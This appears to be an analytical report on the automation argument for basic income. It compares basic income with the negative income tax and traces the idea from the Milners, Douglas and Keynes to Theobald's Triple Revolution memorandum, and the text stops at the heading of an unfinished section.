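# Automation as a reason for basic income: the debate from Friedman and Tobin to 2026

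## What the argument claims, and how basic income differs from a negative income tax

Basic income is a regular cash payment that a government makes to every individual, with no means test and no work requirement. Writers have defended it on many grounds over the past century. One of the best-known arguments is that machines will take over so much paid work that wages can no longer support everyone, so people will need an income that does not depend on a job. Carmody (2017), in *The Resurgence of Universal Basic Income*, quotes the entrepreneur Elon Musk telling a Dubai audience that year that basic income was "going to be necessary". Other people have wanted the same payment, or its close relative the negative income tax, for reasons unrelated to automation. The two groups are easy to confuse, partly because the names overlap and partly because two schemes with different names can have the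 same effect on everyone's income.

### Definitions

The usual reference point is the definition in *About basic income*, on the website of the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), an educational charity. It defines a basic income as a regular cash payment to every individual, rather than to households, with no test of income or of willingness to work. The definition leaves the amount open. In *Basic Income*, the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs (2004) says that the payment can be more or less than a person needs to live on, and that it need not replace other benefits. Carmody, by contrast, takes "basic" to mean that the payment covers some minimum standard of living. Van Parijs therefore thinks it makes no sense to ask whether a country can afford a basic income until someone has named a level and said which benefits would end.

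A guaranteed income is any scheme that keeps a person's or family's income from falling below a set floor. Stanford's *What is Basic Income?* uses the term more narrowly, for unconditional cash that goes only to selected residents of a community. The wider sense fits the American debates of the 1960s better, and in that sense basic income and the negative income tax are both kinds of guaranteed income.

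A negative income tax pays a guaranteed income through the tax system and shrinks the payment as the recipient earns more. *Is a Negative Income Tax Practical?* (Tobin, Pechman and Mieszkowski, 1967) described all such plans by two features, a "basic allowance" and an "offsetting tax" on the recipient's other income. These are now called the guarantee level, which is the payment to someone with no other income, and the withdrawal rate, which is the share of each extra dollar earned that is deducted from the payment. With a guarantee G and a constant withdrawal rate t, a person who earns y receives G − ty, until the payment reaches zero at the break-even income, G/t.

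The American welfare programmes that Tobin and colleagues wanted to reform effectively had a withdrawal rate of 100 percent, because assistance fell by a dollar for every dollar a recipient earned. At that rate the break-even income equals the guarantee, and people who earn less than that gain nothing by working. Cutting the rate to 50 percent restores some reason to work, but it also doubles the break-even income, which brings many more families into the scheme and raises its cost.

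### One example, two schemes

The table applies two schemes to an imaginary village of five adults who earn $150,000 between them. The first is a basic income of $12,000 a year, paid for by a 40 percent tax on all earnings. The second is a negative income tax with a $12,000 guarantee and a 40 percent withdrawal rate, which puts the break-even income at $30,000, plus a 40 percent tax on earnings above that point.

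| Earnings | Basic income: payment | Basic income: tax | Negative income tax: payment | Negative income tax: tax | Net income under either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12,000 | $0 | $12,000 | $0 | $12,000 |
| $10,000 | $12,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 | $0 | $18,000 |
| $20,000 | $12,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 | $0 | $24,000 |
| $30,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $0 | $0 | $30,000 |
| $90,000 | $12,000 | $36,000 | $0 | $24,000 | $66,000 |
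| Total: $150,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $24,000 | $24,000 | $150,000 |

Under the basic income, a villager who earns y dollars ends up with y + 12,000 − 0.4y. Under the negative income tax, a villager who earns less than $30,000 ends up with the same amount. One who earns more ends up with y − 0.4(y − 30,000), which is also the same, because 40 percent of $30,000 is $12,000. Every villager keeps 60 cents of an extra dollar earned in both systems, so the reward for working is the same. Chang, Han and Kim (2024), in *Negative income tax and universal basic income in the eyes of Aiyagari*, prove that the two systems are equivalent for any single tax rate and a balanced budget. Zamora Vargas (2022), in *Welfare without the Welfare State*, quotes the economist Milton Friedman, the negative income tax's best-known advocate, calling a basic income "simply another way to introduce a negative income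 tax", provided that the income tax alongside it has no exemption.

The match depends on the 40 percent rate also applying above the break-even income. If the highest earner in the village paid only 25 percent above that point, she would owe $15,000 instead of the $24,000 she owes under the basic income, and the village would be $9,000 short. A basic income could produce the same result with a tax of 40 percent on the first $30,000 of earnings and 25 percent on the rest. Any schedule of net payments can be called by either name, but actual proposals tend to come with different schedules. The negative income tax that does best in Chang and colleagues' model of the American economy starts from a guarantee of 19.5 percent of average income, withdraws it at roughly 25 cents on the dollar, and taxes income above the break-even point at only 8 percent. Someone who prefers a negative income tax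 to a basic income may actually prefer that pattern, with higher effective rates on the poor than on everybody else.

### What still differs

A basic income and a negative income tax can produce identical net incomes with very different gross budgets. In the village, the basic income collects and pays out $60,000 and the negative income tax $24,000, because the basic income takes money from the better-off and hands part of it back. In Chang and colleagues' national model, a basic income worth 20 percent of average income costs 15.4 percent of GDP, while the negative income tax that reproduces its results costs 3.8 percent. Van Parijs considers the larger figure a superficial measure of cost, since transfers only move purchasing power around and the net contributors lose the same amount under both schemes. That seems right as economics, but it is less helpful to a politician who has to defend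 a published budget and tax rate. Hoynes and Rothstein (2019), in *Universal Basic Income in the US and Advanced Countries*, call any version large enough to increase transfers to poor American families "enormously expensive".

The timing of payments matters more to a person who has just lost a job. A basic income is paid in advance, whatever the recipient earns that month. A negative income tax is by default paid afterwards, once the authorities know the recipient's income, and a family without savings cannot wait for an annual tax return. Tobin and colleagues proposed two solutions. In the first, the government would send every family the full allowance weekly or twice a month, and employers would withhold the offsetting tax. Families who expected no net benefit could opt out. This method is very nearly a basic income. In the second, a family would declare its expected income on a form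 as simple as a postcard and receive the estimated net benefit in instalments, with a final settlement the following April. Van Parijs accepts that prompt payment narrows the gap, but he still sees an advantage in basic income, because uninterrupted payments make it less risky to accept a job that may not last.

The remaining difference is whether the scheme treats people as individuals or as households. BIEN's definition requires payment to individuals, while Tobin and colleagues added up a whole family's income and set its allowance by family size, with smaller additions for later children. Household schemes usually give a couple less than two single people, on the reasoning that sharing a home is cheaper, so officials have to check who lives with whom. Ontario's 2017 pilot, which the province called a basic income, offered up to $16,989 a year to a single person and up to $24,027 to a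 couple, less half of anything they earned. Two people living apart could therefore receive nearly $10,000 more than the same two living together. An LSE explainer objects that such payments are neither individual nor unconditional, and on the definitions above the Ontario scheme was a negative income tax for households.

### The automation rationale and its three premises

Technological unemployment is unemployment caused by machines replacing workers faster than new jobs appear. John Maynard Keynes popularized the term in 1930. The definition does not specify how long the unemployment lasts, which matters a great deal to the case for basic income.

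The philosopher Katharina Nieswandt, in The Conversation's *Basic income after automation?*, sets out what she calls the "Automation Argument". When there was plenty of work to do, a society could reasonably expect people to earn their income and keep public support for those unable to work. As the amount of work shrinks, the labour market turns into a game of musical chairs in which some people must lose however hard they try, and it becomes unfair to refuse them an income for not working. Stated as a reason for policy, this automation rationale needs three premises:

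- the job-loss premise, that machines will lastingly reduce the amount of paid work available;
- the remedy premise, that unconditional cash is the right answer to that loss, and a better one than new jobs, training, insurance or wider ownership of capital;
- the funding premise, that a government can tax or share the output of the machines to pay for the income.

Nieswandt rejects the premise that automation causes job loss. She gives the example of a shoe worker whose new machine halves the time needed to make 100 pairs. The factory has her make 200 pairs instead of sending her home at midday. Nieswandt notes that American output per hour has grown fivefold since 1947, with no fall in hours worked per person. Her stronger claim, that automation has never increased leisure, is wrong over a longer period, since Carmody reports that the average working week has halved over two centuries. But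 Carmody also finds no upward trend in unemployment over that time, which is evidence against the job-loss premise. The historical record is weaker evidence about machines that could do every job, including any new ones, which is the case present-day advocates have in mind.

A temporary loss of work would not be enough to justify a basic income. Martinelli (2019), in *Basic Income, Automation, and Labour Market Change*, points out that displaced workers can suffer for decades even if total employment recovers, and that governments should care about this. But unemployment insurance and retraining are also meant for spells of disruption. An advocate therefore has to defend separately the remedy premise, that the right response is a permanent payment to everyone, because even the most pessimistic forecast of job losses does not establish it.

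The job-loss premise can undermine the funding premise, because lost jobs shrink the earnings available to tax. Suppose machines take over the work of the three villagers who earned $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000, and produce as much as they did. Earnings drop from $150,000 to $90,000, and a 40 percent tax on earnings now raises $36,000, or $7,200 a head. The missing $60,000 has become income for whoever owns the machines. If the village can also tax that income at 40 percent, it can again pay everyone the full $12,000, but it cannot if the owner lives elsewhere or can move the machines. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, apply the same reasoning to an economy where AI can do all essential tasks. They expect the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, to head towards zero, so a basic income would have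 to come out of capital income and grow with it. They also warn that capital moves across borders far more easily than workers do, and that taxing it may require international agreement.

### Two versions of the argument

Advocates give two reasons why displaced workers should get the money. One is to maintain purchasing power. Most customers are wage earners, so an economy that sheds them may be unable to sell what its machines produce. In *Basic income and AI-induced unemployment*, written for the Adam Smith Institute, a British free-market think tank, Axiotes, Woodruff and Santens argue that employers have a harder time finding customers as more people can afford only their basic needs.

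*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models this worry formally. In the model, a firm that automates a task keeps all the savings on wages but bears only a fraction of the lost sales, because the workers it lays off also bought from other firms. Every firm therefore automates more than is good for firms as a group. A basic income paid from general revenue adds a fixed sum to spending, which supports profits and living standards. But it doesn't change what a firm gains or loses by automating one more task, so firms automate exactly as much as before. The result applies to this model and that simple kind of payment, but it shows a limit of the purchasing-power version of the argument, which is that cash can make up for lost demand without slowing the loss of jobs.

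The other account concerns fair shares. Today's machines embody knowledge from earlier generations, and Martinelli describes the view that private owners have appropriated this inheritance, which belongs to everyone. Axiotes and colleagues make a newer claim of this type, that basic income is a "rightful dividend" for people whose data went into training AI. Growiec and colleagues arrive at a similar policy without a theory of entitlement. They observe that everyone has one brain to hire out, while ownership of capital is highly concentrated, so a shift of income from labour to capital widens inequality unless governments intervene.

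The purchasing-power version would fail if public works, exports or spending by the rich kept the factories busy, and it gives no particular reason to pay people who already spend freely. The sharing version would still hold if demand were high. It does not strictly need unemployment either, since a fall in the labour share is enough, and if inherited knowledge gives everyone a claim on output, that claim holds even when everyone has a job. Nieswandt objects that the Automation Argument turns basic income into charity for people who cannot find work and leaves the owners' right to the gains untouched. Her objection is fair against the purchasing-power version but mostly does not apply to the sharing version.

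### Other reasons for an income floor

Martinelli writes that basic income is "not solely (or even primarily)" about automation, and four other reasons recur throughout the literature.

The plainest reason for a basic income is poverty relief. A floor under everyone's income reaches people whom existing aid leaves out, such as the intact families with a low-paid father that Tobin and colleagues found were ineligible in most of the United States. One cash payment could also simplify the welfare system by replacing many programmes with separate rules, although Carmody cites an estimate by the economist Jason Furman that abolishing the administration of the main American schemes would save only about $150 per person a year. Some advocates appeal to individual freedom. Van Parijs, for example, argues that justice requires giving people the means, as well as the right, to live as they wish, including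 the means to turn down a bad job. Another argument is that everyone owns a share in common wealth such as land or minerals.

The common-wealth reason looks much like the sharing version of the automation rationale, and the same writer may use both. The difference is whether the argument would still hold if machines replaced nobody. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built with oil royalties, and the case for that dividend does not involve machines.

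## Machines, purchasing power and the social dividend, 1918 to 1949

In the thirty years after the First World War, a few writers, most of them in Britain, proposed paying an income to everyone. The engineer C. H. Douglas was the best known and the only one who based his case on machines taking over work. The others argued from poverty, personal freedom or public ownership of industry.

### The Milners' state bonus and Russell's "vagabond wage"

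Dennis Milner, a Quaker engineer at the Rowntree company in York, wrote up his plan with his wife Mabel. Their *Scheme for a State Bonus* (Milner and Milner, 1918) proposed giving every man, woman and child in England and Wales five shillings a week at pre-war prices, which they thought just enough to live on. Everyone with an income would pay 20 percent of it into a common pool. Employers and companies would deduct the money at source, as they already did for some taxes, and the Post Office would pay it out. The Milners put the gross cost at £470 million a year and expected savings on poor relief, pensions and health insurance to reduce it to about £400 million, a fifth of pre-war national income. A family of five would receive £65 a year, which was more than it would pay in if its income was below £325.

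Their reasons had nothing to do with machines. They argued that children do not choose their parents and should not suffer for a father's low earnings, and that employers cannot pay a widow with a large family more than a single woman for the same work. They also argued that the Poor Law helped people who had saved nothing and refused those with savings, and that the fear of destitution drove the poorest into badly paid and dangerous jobs. The Milners hoped the bonus would calm the strikes of the period and protect soldiers returning to civilian life. They came closest to a purchasing-power argument when they remarked that better-paid workers would buy more necessities and so absorb some "over-production".

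The Milners wanted more people at work, because each extra worker would add to the pool. Dennis Milner's next book, in 1920, was titled *Higher Production by a Bonus on National Output*. Since the levy fell on profits as well as wages, the pool could have survived a shift of income from workers to owners of machines, but the Milners did not make that argument.

Van Trier (2018), in *Scheme for a State Bonus and the early roots*, reports that the Milners' friend Bertram Pickard counted 22 branches of their State Bonus League by the end of 1918, but that Dennis Milner won only 5.1 percent of the vote when he stood for Parliament that year. The Labour Party's executive rejected the scheme in 1921, objecting that it would raise money without regard to ability to pay and distribute it without regard to need. Van Trier finds it remarkable that the party's long list of criticisms did not include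 paying people who did no work.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed a similar payment in *Roads to Freedom*, also in 1918. He wanted to combine the liberty that anarchists promised with the socialist's reward for labour. Everyone would receive a small income, enough for necessaries, whether they worked or not, and those who did useful work would receive more. An artist who wanted all his time for art could live on the lower sum, which Russell called the "vagabond's wage". Russell believed that science, together with an end to wasteful competition, could keep the whole community in comfort on four hours' work a day. Machinery mattered to him because it made the income affordable. His case did not rest on job losses, since he expected people to choose idleness and did not think that industry would force it on them.

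### Douglas and the purchasing-power gap

In *Social Credit*, Douglas (1924) thought that about a quarter of the available workers, on a seven-hour day, could produce everything the world was able to consume. One horse-power-hour of mechanical energy could replace at least ten hours of human labour, so better machinery meant fewer jobs for a given output. Douglas welcomed this, calling unemployment "a sign of economic progress" and complaining that politicians treated it as a breakdown. The problem, in his view, was that people still needed wages to buy what the machines made.

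He also believed that wages would fall short even with everyone in work. Pullen and Smith (1994), in *Major Douglas and the Banks*, quote the argument from his earlier writing, where he called it the A+B theorem. A firm makes two kinds of payment:

- A payments go to individuals, as wages, salaries and dividends;
- B payments go to other organisations, for raw materials, bank charges and other outside costs.

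The firm has to recover both in its prices, so its goods cost at least A + B, but the public has only A to spend. Suppose a bakery sells £100 of bread a week and pays £30 to its staff and shareholders and £70 to a miller for flour. The staff and shareholders can buy less than a third of the bread with that income. Douglas held that the same was true of industry as a whole, and that no country could buy its own output with the incomes it paid.

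Machines widen the gap because they turn A payments into B payments. If the bakery buys an oven that saves £10 a week in wages and costs £8 a week in interest and wear, the price of the bread falls to £98 but incomes from the bakery fall to £20. Those incomes can then buy about 20 percent of the bread, down from 30 percent. Douglas gave a general form of this arithmetic when he attacked the wage cuts of the early 1920s. If total wages W are less than total prices P, taking the same amount x from both reduces the share of prices that wages can cover, from W/P to (W − x)/(P − x). He pointed out that wages could fall while the charges for capital already installed stayed fixed.

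In his account, exports and bank loans filled the gap and kept industry going. But countries could not all export their surpluses at once, and a loan to a manufacturer became a cost to be recovered from customers later. New money would help only if it reached consumers without first becoming a cost of production.

### The standard objection

Most economists rejected the theorem because Douglas had compared the incomes paid by one firm with a price that included the costs of three. In the bakery example, the miller receives £70, pays £30 of it to his own workers and shareholders, and pays £40 to a farmer, who lives on it or pays it to farmhands. Incomes from the bakery, mill and farm are therefore £30, £30 and £40, which add up to the £100 price of the bread.

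His defenders could reply that the farmer was paid months ago and has already spent the money. But the farmer is also being paid this week, for wheat that will become bread later. As Pullen and Smith explain, B payments made now in producing other goods add to today's spending. While every stage runs at a steady rate, weekly incomes match weekly prices. The same reasoning applies to the oven, since the money that pays for it becomes income for those who make ovens and those who lend money to buy them.

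A shortfall can still occur when someone holds money back. If the bakery sets aside £8 a week for a new oven and spends none of it for ten years, that £8 is in the price of bread but in nobody's income. Keynes, who thought the theorem contained "much mere mystification", wrote in his *General Theory* of 1936 that Douglas would have been "nearer the truth" had he confined his B payments to such reserves. He added that other firms might make up the difference by buying equipment at the same time. The size of any shortfall therefore depends on how much people and firms save and invest in a given year. Shortfalls recur in slumps, but neither accounting nor machinery makes them permanent.

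Pullen and Smith think Keynes was ungenerous to Douglas, who deserves credit for seeing before most economists how much depended on adequate demand. But Douglas's explanation was still wrong, and it was his justification for issuing new money permanently. With idle factories and workers, as in 1933, extra cash for consumers could have raised output. In an economy at full capacity, it would mostly have raised prices. The refutation does not affect the newer worry that each firm ignores the customers other firms lose when it lays off staff, since that argument does not depend on Douglas's gap in the accounts.

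### The national dividend

Douglas's second argument does not depend on the theorem. In the revised *Social Credit* of 1933 he compared the country to a company, "Great Britain, Limited", in which every native-born inhabitant held a share that could not be sold. He argued that production now depended mainly on a "cultural inheritance" of inventions and organisation from earlier generations. Living people held this inheritance in common as "tenants-for-life", and each was due a dividend from it. He expected wages to become small beside this dividend as machines improved. This is an early statement of the fair-shares version of the automation rationale, and whether it holds depends on one's view of inheritance and ownership.

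The book's appendix sets out a scheme for Scotland. A Scottish Treasury would value all the country's capital, including an estimate for the earning power of its people, and pay out 1 percent of the total each year in new credit. Douglas expected this to come to more than £300 a family. Registered shops would also give customers 25 percent off, and the Treasury would reimburse the shops. Douglas based the discount on the ratio of consumption to production. He thought a country that used up three-quarters of what it made, counting new factories as production, should pay three-quarters of the cost.

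The Scottish plan was less generous in its details than in its theory. People whose other income was more than four times the dividend would get nothing. For the first five years, anyone who refused a suitable job in their recorded trade could lose the payment, and so could members of a trade union that broke a wage agreement. Many wages would also fall by a quarter. By this report's definitions, the plan was a guaranteed income with a means test and a temporary work requirement, even though its author regarded employment as increasingly obsolete.

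Social Credit became a mass movement in parts of the British Empire. Widerquist, in *The Deep and Enduring History of Universal Basic Income*, notes that the Social Credit Party governed two western Canadian provinces on and off between 1935 and 1991, but dropped the dividend soon after first taking power. The doctrine also had an antisemitic side. The 1924 edition already accused Jews as a group of promoting collectivism, and Pullen and Smith show that Douglas replaced the theorem in his later books with a supposed conspiracy of Jewish financiers.

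### Keynes and the fifteen-hour week

In "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren" (1930), Keynes also thought that people might, within his lifetime, do all the farming, mining and manufacturing with a quarter of the usual human effort. But he called technological unemployment "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". Barring great wars and a large rise in population, he expected living standards in advanced countries to be four to eight times higher in a hundred years.

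Keynes wanted to share out the work that remained as the need for labour shrank. He believed people would still want some work to feel content, and that three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week might satisfy them for a long time. He did not propose an income for all. Shorter hours can replace such an income only if hourly pay rises enough to make up for the lost time, which requires the gains from machinery to reach workers as well as owners. Keynes assumed they would and did not discuss how. Later advocates of basic income who quote the essay use its forecast of abundance but propose a different remedy.

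### The socialists' dividend and a contract to work

The economist Oskar Lange came to the social dividend in the mid-1930s while trying to show that a socialist economy could use prices as well as a capitalist one. If the state owned the factories and the land, it would receive the profits and rents, and Lange proposed giving each citizen a share of them on top of wages. He insisted that this share must not influence anyone's choice of occupation, so that differences in pay would still draw workers to where they were needed. Abba Lerner took up the idea and, as Zamora Vargas notes, argued in *The Economics of Control* that the tax system could distribute the dividend.

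Neither man based his case on job loss, but public ownership solves the problem in the earlier example of the village whose machines belong to someone who lives elsewhere. When a publicly owned machine replaces a worker, the saved wage goes to the state, which can pay it out as a larger dividend. This requires the state to own the machines, which is a much bigger change than a new tax.

Van Trier also traces the phrase "social dividend" through the Oxford socialist G. D. H. Cole. Cole was listed as a supporter of the State Bonus League's principles, and in 1929 he cited the Milners' scheme as a model for what he later called a social dividend. The economist James Meade, a member of Cole's discussion group, included such a payment in a 1935 policy outline for the Labour Party and defended the idea for the rest of his life. In 1944 Cole described the dividend as the citizens' share in "the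 common heritage", which is close to Douglas's language but leaves out his theory of money.

In 1943 the writer and politician Juliet Rhys-Williams published a plan to merge taxes and benefits. It was an alternative to the Beveridge report, the blueprint for Britain's post-war system of social insurance. Milton Friedman, who was drafting a negative income tax in the same decade, described her plan as identical to his own. Zamora Vargas disagrees, citing the historian Peter Sloman's finding that her first version required workers to sign a "social contract" binding them to take full part in the labour market. That requirement makes sense only if there are jobs for them. Rhys-Williams was writing in wartime, when the government needed every worker it could find, and her plan assumes the opposite of the premise that machines will eliminate jobs.

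### Were they forerunners of basic income?

Historians disagree about how many of these schemes belong to the history of basic income. Widerquist counts nearly all of them, along with Louisiana senator Huey Long's 1934 plan, in a "first wave" of support between 1910 and 1940, though he grants that most of the advocates hardly knew of one another and tended to use different names for their schemes. Van Trier, who is more selective, calls the state bonus the first known modern and "full blown" proposal, because the Milners offered cash, estimated the cost, explained the administration and did not base their case on rights to land.

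Zamora Vargas dates the start of basic income later, to Friedman. He says that Friedman's predecessors never had a detailed plan that a government could realistically have carried out, and that the great majority attached duties such as work to the payment. He and Anton Jäger develop this view in their book *Welfare for Markets*. He is right about work requirements in the case of Rhys-Williams and partly right in the case of Douglas, but neither the Milners nor Russell attached such a duty. The Milners also specified a tax rate, a budget and a way to deliver the money, and Zamora Vargas himself dates the earliest tax-funded guaranteed income to their scheme.

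He has a better case on the reasons behind the schemes. In his account, British economists before the war thought in terms of needs that everyone shared, while Friedman's generation cared about leaving people free to choose. The Milners did set their five shillings by "primal needs", which they took to be nearly the same for everyone. Even here the break is not complete, because Dennis Milner also argued in 1919 that cash was better than handing out goods, which he thought inflexible and wasteful.

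These writers' influence on later ones is harder to establish. Van Trier traces the state bonus through Cole and Meade to the British debates of the 1980s, but the original pamphlet was forgotten until scholars rediscovered it around 1990.

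## Robert Theobald and the Triple Revolution memorandum, 1963 to 1966

In the early 1960s the economist Robert Theobald made an argument in the United States much like the one C. H. Douglas had made in Britain, but without relying on Douglas's theory of money. He said machines were taking the jobs that gave people the money to buy what machines produced. In May 1963 the weekly *The Nation* devoted a whole issue to his essay, and later that year he published it as a book, *Free Men and Free Markets*. According to The Nation's *This Week in 'Nation' History*, Theobald thought economists were still studying how to share out scarce resources when the country's chief problem had become abundance. He expected unemployment to rise among the unskilled, older workers and young people looking for a first job, and wrote that "no conceivable rate of economic growth" would prevent it. He therefore argued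 that retraining and unemployment insurance would not be enough and that every citizen should have an unconditional income.

Theobald thought the old pattern of recovery would fail because of cybernation, the new word for production run by computers joined to self-regulating machines. Theobald (1964), in *Cybernation and Human Rights*, contrasted it with the automation of the previous decade. An automated line could turn a block of metal into a finished engine block without human help, but its inflexibility limited the number of people it could replace. A computer controlling the line could make decisions, and a few people could supervise the whole system. Theobald expected such systems to take over all repetitive work, mental as well as physical, in the fairly near future. He cited unnamed authorities who thought that 10 percent or even 2 percent of the labour force would be enough for conventional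 production. He welcomed the prospect, likening it to "the lifting of the curse of Adam".

### The argument sent to President Johnson

On 22 March 1964 a group calling itself the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum that made Theobald's case to a much larger audience. Its three revolutions were cybernation, nuclear weapons that had made war unwinnable, and the worldwide demand for human rights. Most of the text concerned cybernation, and the argument ran as follows:

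1. Computers joined to self-regulating machines can produce almost without limit, and they need less and less human labour.
2. Americans gain the right to consume mainly by holding a job. The Employment Act of 1946 assumed that anyone who wanted work could find it and support a family on the pay.
3. Displaced workers fall back on unemployment insurance or relief and become "minimum consumers". Firms do not make the goods these people would have bought, so other workers lose their jobs too.
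4. The link between jobs and income therefore acts as "the main brake" on what the machines could produce.
5. Society should guarantee every individual and every family an adequate income "as a matter of right", whether or not they do what people usually call work.

The spiral of lost wages and lost sales is the purchasing-power version of the automation argument for basic income, without Douglas's claim that incomes fall short even when everyone has a job. Most economists of the time thought the government could make up any shortfall by spending more on schools, roads, housing and foreign aid.

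The committee agreed that these needs existed and that cybernation could help to meet them, but replied that Congress kept rejecting or delaying such spending. This political objection applies at least as strongly to the committee's own remedy, since a Congress that balked at paying for schools was unlikely to pay everyone an income. The memorandum also contained good evidence for the economists' position. Military and space spending absorbed about 10 percent of national output, directly employed 6 to 8 million people and indirectly supported at least as many again, for a total of at least 12 million of some 69 million jobs. The committee cited these figures to warn of what would happen if the arms budget shrank, but the figures also show that public spending could keep millions at work in an economy that already had computers.

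### The figures

Output per hour of work had grown by more than 3.5 percent a year in 1961, 1962 and 1963, faster than both the historical and the postwar average. The committee called 1960 the start of the "first visible upsurge" of cybernation and expected the rate to keep climbing. At 3.5 percent a year, the labour needed for a fixed output halves in about twenty years, but unemployment need not rise if output grows as fast as productivity and the labour force combined. The committee estimated that output had to grow by $30 billion a year just to keep unemployment from rising, and by another $40 to $60 billion to bring it down to an acceptable level. American output was then a little over $600 billion, so the first sum was growth of roughly 5 percent. That is fast, but a government could aim for it, and these figures do not support Theobald's claim that no conceivable growth would be enough.

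Official unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5 percent since 1960. It was about 15 percent among teenagers and about 30 percent among Black teenagers. The committee thought the official count of 4 million unemployed was far too low because it left out people who had given up looking. It estimated that over 8 million people wanted work but had none, which would mean an unemployment rate above 10 percent. The committee was right about discouraged workers, but it did not show how it arrived at 8 million.

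Later the same year official unemployment fell to 5.1 percent, or 3.6 million people. Theobald kept his own estimate at around eight million and attributed the drop mainly to people giving up looking for work. He may have been right about some of them. But if a rising rate is evidence that machines are taking jobs and a falling rate is evidence that displaced workers have stopped looking, the unemployment figures can't count against the theory.

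Employment is a better test, and the committee's most striking number was about jobs. The economy added 4.3 million jobs between 1957 and 1962, but the committee credited only about 200,000 of them to private industry "through its own efforts". Well over half of the 4.3 million were in the public sector, mostly in teaching. The committee did not explain why it left out a good many of the remaining private jobs. It may have excluded services, where it admitted that hiring continued, and firms that depended on government orders. By the committee's own account, excessive unemployment had begun about six years before 1964, so the comparison starts just before a slump and ends in the middle of it. Private hiring is weak in a slump whatever the state of technology. The growth of public employment, including teaching, is also evidence that there was more work to do.

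The committee also reported that a durable machine could cost as little as one-third of the yearly wage of the worker it replaced. At that price it would pay for itself in four months, running costs aside. Robert Cunningham, a philosopher at the University of San Francisco, answered in the conservative journal Modern Age by citing the economist Yale Brozen's estimate that automating American manufacturing as fully as existing technology allowed would cost $2.5 trillion. Manufacturers were spending about $15 billion a year on all new plant and equipment, so the work would take more than 160 years even if they spent the whole sum on automation. The two figures are compatible, because the cost of the cheapest machine for the easiest task is a poor guide to the average cost, but Brozen's is more useful for judging how fast jobs could disappear.

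The evidence for a "permanent impoverished and jobless class" was thinner. The poorest fifth of Americans received 4.9 percent of total income in 1944 and 4.7 percent in 1963, a small change over a period that mostly preceded the supposed revolution. Michael Harrington, who signed the memorandum, was more cautious the next year in *Statues of Daedalus* (Harrington, 1965). He thought official figures on productivity, skills and chronic unemployment already showed that the nature of work was changing, but granted that they did not yet prove the larger claims about its future.

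### Jobs for the transition, and a dissenting footnote

The committee expected the old system to take years to disappear, and it proposed a programme for the transition. The government would train an extra 100,000 teachers a year, help build up to a million low-cost homes a year, and pay for public transport, power stations and public works. An excess profits tax would help cover the cost. Unions would bargain for the unemployed as well as for their members. The committee rejected calls to slow technological change, but wanted the government to use its licensing powers to regulate the speed of cybernation.

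These plans were hard to reconcile with the committee's remark that promises of jobs were "a cruel and dangerous hoax" on Black and white workers who lacked education or were too old to retrain. They were also small compared with the 8 million jobs the committee thought were needed. It wanted at least $2 billion a year for public works and estimated that each billion would create 150,000 to 200,000 jobs. Two billion dollars would therefore create 300,000 to 400,000 jobs, at most a twentieth of the total. At that rate, creating all 8 million through public works would have cost $40 to $53 billion a year.

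Theobald and James Boggs, a Detroit car worker who had written about automation in his own industry, refused to endorse this part. In a footnote they argued that machines, not people, would fill new openings for conventional work, so job programmes belonged to the age of scarcity. Much of the dispute was about whether machines would fill those openings. Cunningham asked readers of Modern Age to imagine 50 million free robots entering factories and offices. People would still want goods and services that the robots did not fully supply, he argued, so displaced workers would face a hard search for new jobs but not permanent unemployment. He assumed that some work would be left for humans, while Theobald and Boggs assumed that machines would take that too, and the statistics of 1964 could not show who was right about the long run.

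### Basic Economic Security

The memorandum gave no amount for the guaranteed income and no estimate of its cost. The committee said little about how to pay for it beyond the tax on excess profits and the observation that wealth produced by machines "is still wealth". Theobald had a more definite plan, which he called Basic Economic Security. Peel (1967) described it in *The Negative Income Tax and Other Welfare Proposals*, a study for the Library of Congress that she revised in March 1968.

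Theobald started from the income tax exemptions, which he believed Congress had originally meant to protect the income a family needs for a reasonable standard of living. Wartime taxes and inflation had since reduced their value. He first proposed an allowance of $1,000 for each adult and $600 for each child, and later raised these to $1,050 and $650, to grow by at least 5 percent a year. If a family's private income fell short of its total allowance, the government would pay the full difference. It would also pay a premium of 10 percent on the family's income from work or property. Citizens and anyone who had lived in the country for five years would qualify.

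A family of two adults and two children has an allowance of $3,400. If the family has $2,000 of private income, the government adds $1,400 to bring it up to the allowance and a $200 premium, for a total of $3,600.

| Private income | Gap filled | Premium | Total income |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $3,400 | $0 | $3,400 |
| $1,000 | $2,400 | $100 | $3,500 |
| $2,000 | $1,400 | $200 | $3,600 |
| $3,000 | $400 | $300 | $3,700 |

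This is a guaranteed income with a withdrawal rate of 90 percent, so the break-even income is about $3,780. The family in the example, which earned $2,000, is $200 better off than one that earned nothing. Theobald offered the premium partly for fairness and partly to make the plan easier to accept. He later conceded that some negative income tax proposals achieved the same purpose less clumsily.

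Theobald was not worried about the weak reward for work because he expected there to be little work. As Peel explains, a strong incentive has little value in an economy with few jobs, because when people outnumber openings it only increases competition for them. The reasoning is consistent, but the plan has a serious weakness if the forecast is wrong. If jobs were available, a parent who worked a whole year for $2,000 would keep only $200 of it. Milton Friedman and James Tobin, who expected recipients to find work, proposed much lower withdrawal rates.

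Theobald regarded the payments as bare subsistence. The Social Security Administration's 1964 poverty line, as quoted by the free-market foundation FEE, was $3,130 for a non-farm family of four and $1,540 for a person living alone. His payments would have lifted the family just over the line but left the single adult almost a third below it.

Theobald also wanted the income to be an absolute constitutional right that no agency or court could suspend. He argued that a government that could withhold the payment would have power over everyone who lived on it. The journalist Henry Hazlitt ridiculed this provision. The income would gradually replace social security, unemployment insurance, relief and housing subsidies. Unlike Friedman, Theobald hoped this would lead to a new kind of society rather than a return to unrestricted competition. In that society, students would draw a salary, perhaps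 from the age of 14, because he considered studying at least as relevant as factory work.

### Signers and reception

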